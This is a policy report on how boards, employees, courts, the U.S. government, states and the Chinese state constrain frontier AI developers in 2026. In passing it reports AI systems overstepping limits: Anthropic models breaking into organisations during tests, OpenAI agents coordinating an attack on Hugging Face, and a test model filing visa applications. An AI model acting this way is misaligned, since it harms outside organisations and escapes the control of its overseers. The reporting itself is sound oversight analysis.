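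Anthropic made a similar choice in August, after its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the previous version, the board had to approve any changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The trustees' advice on this change is not public.

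A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops while its competitors continue, the frontier will keep advancing, and a less careful company may lead it. But the new condition gives the least protection when competitors are closest. Anthropic and OpenAI have overtaken each other for the top score within a few months, so Anthropic could often say truthfully that it had no significant lead. Anthropic still paused in August, which suggests that a company may stop after an accident even if it won't promise to stop in advance.

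### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees have little formal power at either company. Anthropic created a class of stock for staff other than the founders, but it carries votes only on limited matters. Employees have influence mainly because they are hard to replace.

In 2023 that influence worked because nearly all employees wanted the same thing and Microsoft had offered them jobs. People who resign over safety usually go alone or in small groups. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. Altman accepted that OpenAI had more to do. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. These departures alerted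 outsiders to possible problems, but there is no public evidence that any of them stopped a training run or a release.

Employee equity may make collective action over safety less likely. An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares loses money if a delay lowers the share price. A public listing could weaken that effect because employees who have sold some shares can better afford to leave. Anthropic let its non-founder employees sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal.

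Outside evaluators don't have this conflict if someone else pays them or their contracts protect them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The voluntary White House accord later that month also provided for outside auditors.

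OpenAI had already let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, published their own investigation on 26 August. They were working after the attack, whereas evaluators inside the company in May might have understood the agents' message board before it happened. To do that, they would need access to unreleased models and internal logs, and permission to report their findings without the company's approval. Even then, they could only warn management unless their contracts also let them halt a run.

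### Do these structures constrain management?

The only evidence that a company is constrained comes from cases where management wanted to go ahead and somebody else prevented it. A company that pauses because its chief executive thinks it wise is showing voluntary restraint.

The clearest such case is the restructuring. OpenAI's leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight, but two state officials made them keep it. The officials could do this only because OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and they had a legal duty to protect its mission. The original structure therefore mattered even though its board had lost to Altman a year earlier. Kolter's two requests for delay are weaker examples, since management apparently didn't resist them.

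Anthropic has had no comparable public case. The trust may influence management in private, and choosing sympathetic directors could prevent conflicts. Anthropic also warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, which makes it harder for shareholders to complain if it does. But these arrangements mostly protect the company's leaders from investors. If the leaders themselves wanted to move too fast, the trust would have to stop them, which it has never had to do in public.

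Commercial pressure can also influence decisions without any votes. In 2023, OpenAI's directors lost to investors with no voting power and employees who could leave. Anthropic made its pause pledge depend on its competitive position. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework that lacks the commitment to stop development at critical capability. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking this weaker document, so it faces the least legal risk for breaking some of its strongest promises.

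The structures have slowed particular releases and preserved some outside oversight, but the evidence that they could stop a determined chief executive is weak. OpenAI's own listing may be a better test. The company doesn't plan to go public before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. One observer told Fortune that if investors dislike the structure, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms. It can't end the California memorandum alone, because both sides must consent in writing.

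## How the United States government can direct developers

No U.S. federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. Officials who want a developer to change its behavior have to persuade it or use powers that Congress created for other purposes, such as buying military equipment and controlling exports. In 2026 the Trump administration used both powers on Anthropic. The company refused one demand and challenged it in court, but it obeyed the other almost immediately.

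### Federal powers from persuasion to nationalisation

The order in this table is rough, because a weak power can still hurt a company that depends on the government.

| Lever | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | None needed | A company can refuse, or agree and then do little |
| Procurement | Contracts and federal purchasing laws | A company can give up government business; officials can't use contracts to punish speech |
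| Investigation | Federal Trade Commission Act; subpoenas from Congress | Slow, and usually ends in a report or settlement |
| Export control | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Reaches foreign access, not use by Americans at home |
| Compulsory supply | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Needs a link to national defence; largely untested on AI models |
| Nationalisation | In most cases, a new act of Congress | The owners must receive compensation, and staff can resign |

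Procurement can affect how a model behaves as well as what it costs. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to stop federal agencies from using AI models with ideological biases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer could build a separate version for the government, but if that costs too much, the developer has a reason to change the model it sells to everyone.

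The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over documents, as it did in 2024 for its study of cloud partnerships. It can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices, so a developer that breaks a public promise about safety might face a deception case. The commission would have to show that the promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them.

Export law covers technology as well as physical goods, and giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence without first publishing a general rule, which makes export control much faster than an investigation. Deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

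Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Another part of the act lets officials demand information. President Joe Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

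It is much less clear whether the act could force a developer to remove a model's safeguards. The government could argue that it was only ordering a product the developer already makes. The developer could reply that a model without safeguards is a different product, and that an order to build one violates its freedom of speech. Most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

The president probably can't nationalise a developer without Congress. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Woodrow Wilson had that authority when he took over the railways in 1917, and the government ran them until 1920.

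The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when it listed, which is over a third of what the federal government collects in a year. A temporary takeover would cost less than a permanent one. In either case the government would get the model weights, the contracts and any chips the company owned, but it couldn't make the researchers stay. The OpenAI crisis of 2023 suggests that losing them would matter a lot.

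### The Defense Department and Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human deciding to fire.

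The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed, and most of its account is undisputed. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

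Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might be open to sabotage. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Treating Claude as important enough to compel its supply is inconsistent with treating it as too dangerous to use.

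Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February, though Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. He did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

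Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, whose full value of $200 million is about 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which rents their data centres and earns nearly half its revenue through their platforms.

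Hegseth issued formal designations in early March under two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The court also concluded that officials didn't really fear sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, telling it they were "very close".

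The other challenge went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled for the government, two to one.

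The difference lay partly in the wording of the statutes, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The law at issue in California covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

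This reading gives the department a lot of discretion. Every leading American developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the department could presumably treat any of them the same way. The department would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the majority left most of that judgment to the secretary.

Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that the department announced its conclusion before finding reasons for it, and that developers won't build safeguards if they can be excluded for one the Pentagon dislikes. The government's best argument is that a private supplier shouldn't be able to decide which lawful operations the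 armed forces carry out. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to defence, which is what Hegseth first ordered.

Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals court's ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

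The department never got Claude on its own terms, but in May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Hegseth had told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A developer can keep its own model out of a use it considers dangerous, but it can't prevent that use while competitors are willing to supply their models for it.

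### The export directive on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. The models were evidently Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced together that month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the directive, relying mainly on a law firm's briefing and a research note.

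The apparent reason was fear of hacking. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic had reported that an earlier preview version could find serious security flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers without human help. A foreign government or criminal group with access to such a model could use it to break into American systems.

Officials had restricted only foreign access, but Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The restriction therefore took the model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index off the market in the month of its release. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

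The Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Fable line was back on general sale by September at the latest, when Anthropic released an upgraded version, Claude Fable 5.1. The suspension therefore lasted weeks or months.

Anthropic had much less room to resist the export order than it had in its dispute with the Pentagon, because ignoring an export order risks prosecution, while rejecting a contract means losing a customer. It also could not replace the lost business with other customers, since it could not safely serve anyone until it had a reliable way to check nationality. A developer with such a system could have kept serving Americans, so the next directive of this kind may do less damage in the United States.

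Export control works this way only on models that a company keeps on its own servers, because a licence requirement cannot recall copies of weights that have already been published. The directive also gave foreign customers a reason to look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models as a hedge against losing access, and the strongest of those are Chinese. Each use of this power may therefore reduce the number of foreign customers that the United States can cut off later.

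### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's main response to the accidents of the summer was much gentler. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell the leading models to a large share of business customers, were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

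- controls on each model's abilities and behaviour, during training and after release, including checks that it doesn't hack systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves.

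Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

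El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that nothing the administration had released by early October gave the force a role in enforcing the accord. But the force's members have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company, and Michael helps decide which AI the Pentagon buys. Developers therefore have good reason to cooperate with the force, even though it can't order them to do anything.

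The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. Officials did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

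Michael is also building a system through which developers will warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late reports. Early warning could be very useful, given how long OpenAI took to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But Michael negotiated with Anthropic over military uses of Claude and wrote the memorandum justifying the company's designation as a supply chain risk. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon might reasonably worry about how he would use its reports.

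Kupor has said that the government won't rely only on companies' assurances. In an October interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards, and officials could still check compliance and pursue enforcement. He also mentioned existing product liability law, which lets people sue over harm from defective products. He opposed a broad slowdown because other countries would keep going.

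Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and set the first deadlines. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would put internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

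No court could fine a company for missing these dates, but the accord could gain some legal force indirectly. Pentagon officials could write the same controls into contracts, where breaking them would have consequences. A company that falsely told the public or its shareholders that it had an independent auditor could face a case for deception or securities fraud. Through these routes, it would be easier to punish a company for false statements than for weak safeguards.

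The companies will also choose their own auditors. The value of a board committee depends on who can replace its members. OpenAI already has a safety committee with the formal power to halt a release. At Meta and SpaceX, Zuckerberg and Musk could remove an independent director who objected to a launch.

### Binding duties under state law

The most direct legal duties on American developers come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply mainly to large developers.

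| | White House accord | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Internal controls | The company must publish its plan and follow it | The company must publish its plan |
| Serious incidents | A federal reporting system is in preparation | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

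California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Because the same companies operate in both states, they will probably file most incident reports by New York's shorter deadline.

The accord is stricter than SB 53 on outside audits, because California's legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53. The Illinois bill that Bommasani and colleagues described in 2025 would require annual audits of the companies it covers, making the accord's most demanding promise a legal duty for them.

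The fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The laws probably work more through disclosure, because regulators, journalists and investors can compare a company's conduct with its published plan. California and New York can impose clearer duties than Washington has, but their laws don't let a state official stop a training run or withdraw a model, so they have nothing as forceful as the export directive.

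On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expect the order to face legal obstacles. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court victory or an act of Congress to override one. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, but Congress had not enacted it by July.

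### How developers influence the government

Companies also pressure officials, and they don't all want the same thing. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

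A national standard could appeal to companies because it would save them from following fifty sets of rules, and to supporters of regulation because it could be stronger than any state law. But it could also be much weaker and still prevent states from acting. So when a developer asks for federal regulation, its position on overriding state law is at least as informative as its general support for rules.

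Lobbying also works through personal access. Jensen Huang lobbied the administration for permission to sell H200 chips in China and got it. He and the other executives signed the accord over lunch at the White House. The accord partly restated Anthropic's and OpenAI's own plans, because its external audits resemble the outside evaluations that Amodei and Altman had already promised to allow.

Court briefs are a more open form of influence. Four technology trade associations filed one in Washington in support of Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. For the employees who signed, the risk that their own companies could be targeted next seems to have outweighed any commercial advantage those companies could gain if the Pentagon excluded a competitor.

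The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027. Any AI bill that the old Congress hasn't passed by then lapses, and supporters have to introduce it again. Either chamber can investigate developers without the president's agreement, but a law imposing new duties on them would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation even though some industry leaders have asked for it. Unless he changes his mind, Congress is more likely to question developers than to regulate them before his term ends in January 2029.

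## How the Chinese government directs its developers

Unlike American companies, Chinese companies must pass a government review before they offer a generative AI service to the public. The party-state (the Communist Party and the state bodies it leads) can also decide who may buy an AI company, which foreign chips the company may import and whether its researchers may travel. Officials have used all of these powers since 2025, mostly to block companies' actions. There is much less evidence that officials choose which models companies build.

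### The companies and their owners

| Developer | Ownership | Models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Independent; its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it | DeepSeek |
| Moonshot AI | Independent, with private investors | Kimi |
| Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) | Independent, listed in Hong Kong | GLM |
| Alibaba | Technology group (online retail, cloud computing) | Qwen |
| ByteDance | Technology group (TikTok and its Chinese sister app) | Doubao |
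| Tencent | Technology group (games, the WeChat app) | Hunyuan |
| Xiaomi | Technology group (phones, cars) | MiMo |

The independent companies have ties to the groups. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, and Tencent was among the biggest outside investors when DeepSeek first raised money, in June 2026.

Liang held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before that round and supplied about $3 billion of the $7.4 billion it raised, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most other investors had to buy into a partnership that he manages, which gave them no votes and barred them from selling for five years. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, invested directly instead and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The fund had at one point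 planned to lead the round, but it put in only about $150 million, or 0.3% of a company worth $50 billion.

The state's share has probably grown since. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Zhipu has relied on public money for longer. In March 2025 it raised funds from state-owned investors in three cities.

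### What officials can do

| Power | Who holds it | One documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and content rules | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | ByteDance and Alibaba switched off humanlike chatbots, July 2026 |
| Investment | National and local state funds | Voting stake in DeepSeek, June 2026 |
| Special shares | State-owned investors, some linked to the CAC | 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a board seat, 2021 |
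| Guidance on chips | CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner | Order to stop buying an Nvidia chip, September 2025 |
| Procurement | Ministries and local governments | A Shenzhen district used DeepSeek for office work, 2025 |
| Review of foreign investment | NDRC | Reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, 2026 |
| Control of technology exports | Ministry of Commerce | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered models, October 2026 |
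| Travel limits | State Council (the cabinet) and the agencies under it | Exit bans on Manus's founders, 2026 |
| Local subsidies | Cities and provinces | Shenzhen's vouchers for training compute |

The Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and the service's output must reflect "core socialist values". The rules don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China. The CAC can therefore use the rules to delay a chatbot's launch, but not to stop a training run.

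Newer CAC rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality to form a lasting emotional bond with the user. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent each gave up a popular feature rather than test how far the rules went. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled the custom characters in their Doubao and Qwen apps before the rules took effect, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested because they lost their chat histories.

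Special shares give the state a seat on a company's board for little money. In 2021 a state-owned investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. That subsidiary holds licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese news and video services, so the seat's most obvious use is supervising content. There is no public evidence that the director decides which models ByteDance's researchers train.

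Subsidies matter most to small developers. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year in vouchers for training compute, which is less than 1% of what DeepSeek raised in June.

### Keeping companies and people in China

Manus, a start-up whose AI agent does tasks such as market research and coding, tried to leave China. It raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. Neither company had asked for Chinese approval of the sale or the move, according to The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk*.

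China's Commerce Ministry opened an investigation in January 2026 into Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus. Regulators summoned Manus's two co-founders to Beijing in March and barred them from leaving the country. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission ordered the companies to undo the sale (Business Standard, *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Manus announced in August that it would become independent again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)).

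Beijing reversed the completed sale of a Singapore-based company to an American one. It could do this partly because the founders were in China and couldn't leave. A company whose founders had all emigrated might have been able to resist. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so the case is about the sale of Chinese technology and talent in general, not control of a frontier model.

By May, officials were also requiring some founders, executives and researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* attributes this to unnamed sources, who said officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and managers of state companies.

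On 15 September, a State Council regulation gave the travel controls a clearer legal basis by allowing exit bans on people thought to endanger China's "industrial or technological" security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). The spouses and children of some executives now also need approval to travel abroad, even for holidays, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026).

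These limits keep skills in the country but could also discourage people from working on advanced AI there. An ambitious engineer might leave before becoming important enough to be put on the list.

### Why so many release open weights

Chinese developers gain users and trust by publishing their weights, but give up revenue. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis by specialists in Chinese technology policy, describes openness as a strategy for companies close behind the frontier. Foreign customers who wouldn't send data to a server in China can run the model on their own machines. The customer or a foreign cloud company then supplies the chips, which helps a developer that is short of them.

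Releasing open models can cost a developer a lot of revenue. Huang and Li report in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* that DeepSeek's share of AI usage on the American platform Vercel rose from 1% in April 2026 to 23% in June, but its share of spending stayed in the low single digits. Some of DeepSeek's investors have pressed it to find more ways to charge. Liang nevertheless promised them that the company would keep developing open models.

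Officials didn't need to order companies to release open models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu each keep some models closed and open others, which looks more like commercial choice than a common instruction. Beijing approved of the open releases because it saw the spread of Chinese models as soft power. By July 2026 it was having doubts. The Commerce Ministry met with those three companies about limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*.

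On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of export controls. Of the 23 that concern AI, the draft would ban the export of six and require licences for the other 17. A licence would be necessary to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in California's SB 53
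- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The second test matters more in practice than the first. According to ChinaTalk, the most compute used to train any released Chinese model is estimated at about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP, but four models have more than 2 trillion parameters. One is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. Many Chinese models use only a small part of the network for each token, which saves compute. At six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would have had to train the model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

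Open release would still be fairly easy under the draft. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, and the Commerce Ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development (Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models online, whereas the American directive on Claude Fable 5 cut off online access.

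Only the duty to register exports in advance took effect immediately. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that registration is not the same as a licence. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another independent developer, had completed registration for open release and foreign use, according to a state-media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*).

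So far the ministry has gathered information about releases and is not known to have blocked any. But it could stop granting automatic licences, and the top-ten test is vague enough for the ministry to apply it to almost any leading model.

### How chip limits affect Chinese developers

American export rules keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese officials have added their own limits. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of the more powerful H200. Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to develop their own" (Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*).

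This guidance has kept a large amount of computing power from Chinese developers. About 29,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November could have completed 20 such runs at once. Beijing evidently accepted slowing its developers for a while so that Chinese chip makers would have customers.

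Those chip makers held 41% of China's AI accelerator market by May 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other chip makers run powerful models better, and its V4 model, released in April, runs on Huawei chips. Alibaba designs its own accelerators. Developers also rent computing power abroad, and they save compute through model designs like Qwen's and through distillation.

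Money alone can't solve the shortage. An analyst cited in Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026) argues that DeepSeek has no reason to match its American rivals' computing budgets if it can't buy the hardware. The October round makes this argument less convincing, because a company with no use for more compute would have little need for another $16 billion.

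### Arms of the state, or commercial firms?

Some people regard Chinese developers as arms of the state, and they have good reason to, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every Chinese organisation to support state intelligence work. No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused an order from Beijing or sued over one, whereas Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won part of its case.

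The companies' behaviour is harder to reconcile with that view. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its answers. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the CAC sent officials to both companies because it feared they had leaked military, police and corporate information to the United States. Anthropic is a competitor, and the CAC has not published any findings. If the accusation is true, two of China's best developers put getting better training data ahead of protecting state secrets.

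The opposite claim is that the developers are commercial firms, and that the state follows and sometimes restrains them. DeepSeek, for example, became famous before the national AI fund owned any of it. Officials have also adjusted policy after hearing from companies. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that several provinces cut power bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips, after ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent complained that the chips used more electricity.

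Two lawyers quoted in UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* said the October export draft reflected several of the companies' concerns. Their comments first appeared on a state-media account, and state media have an interest in making the government look accommodating. But the draft was milder than some ideas officials had discussed in July, such as delaying public releases.

The Chinese government has overruled its developers, reversing the Manus sale and keeping companies from buying chips they wanted. Founders and managers probably still choose the research, prices and release plans, within limits that officials can tighten at short notice. Those limits are strictest where technology, people or ownership might leave the country. Companies seem to have the most freedom in deciding what to train, though officials could take that away too.

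### Is there a national project to build general AI?

There is no public evidence that China has a centralised AI project, with one leadership, a shared budget and a large pool of chips. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Its main target is more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

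The clearest ambition to build AGI comes from a private founder, DeepSeek's Liang. He repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that AGI remained his goal, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

The Chinese government's spending also suggests that it is not in a hurry to build AGI. Its national AI fund has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) to invest across the industry, about 1% of the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 alone. China's developers also divide a scarce supply of chips among themselves and compete for the same customers. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have pooled their chips by now, and would be less willing to let them publish the weights of their best models for American companies to study.

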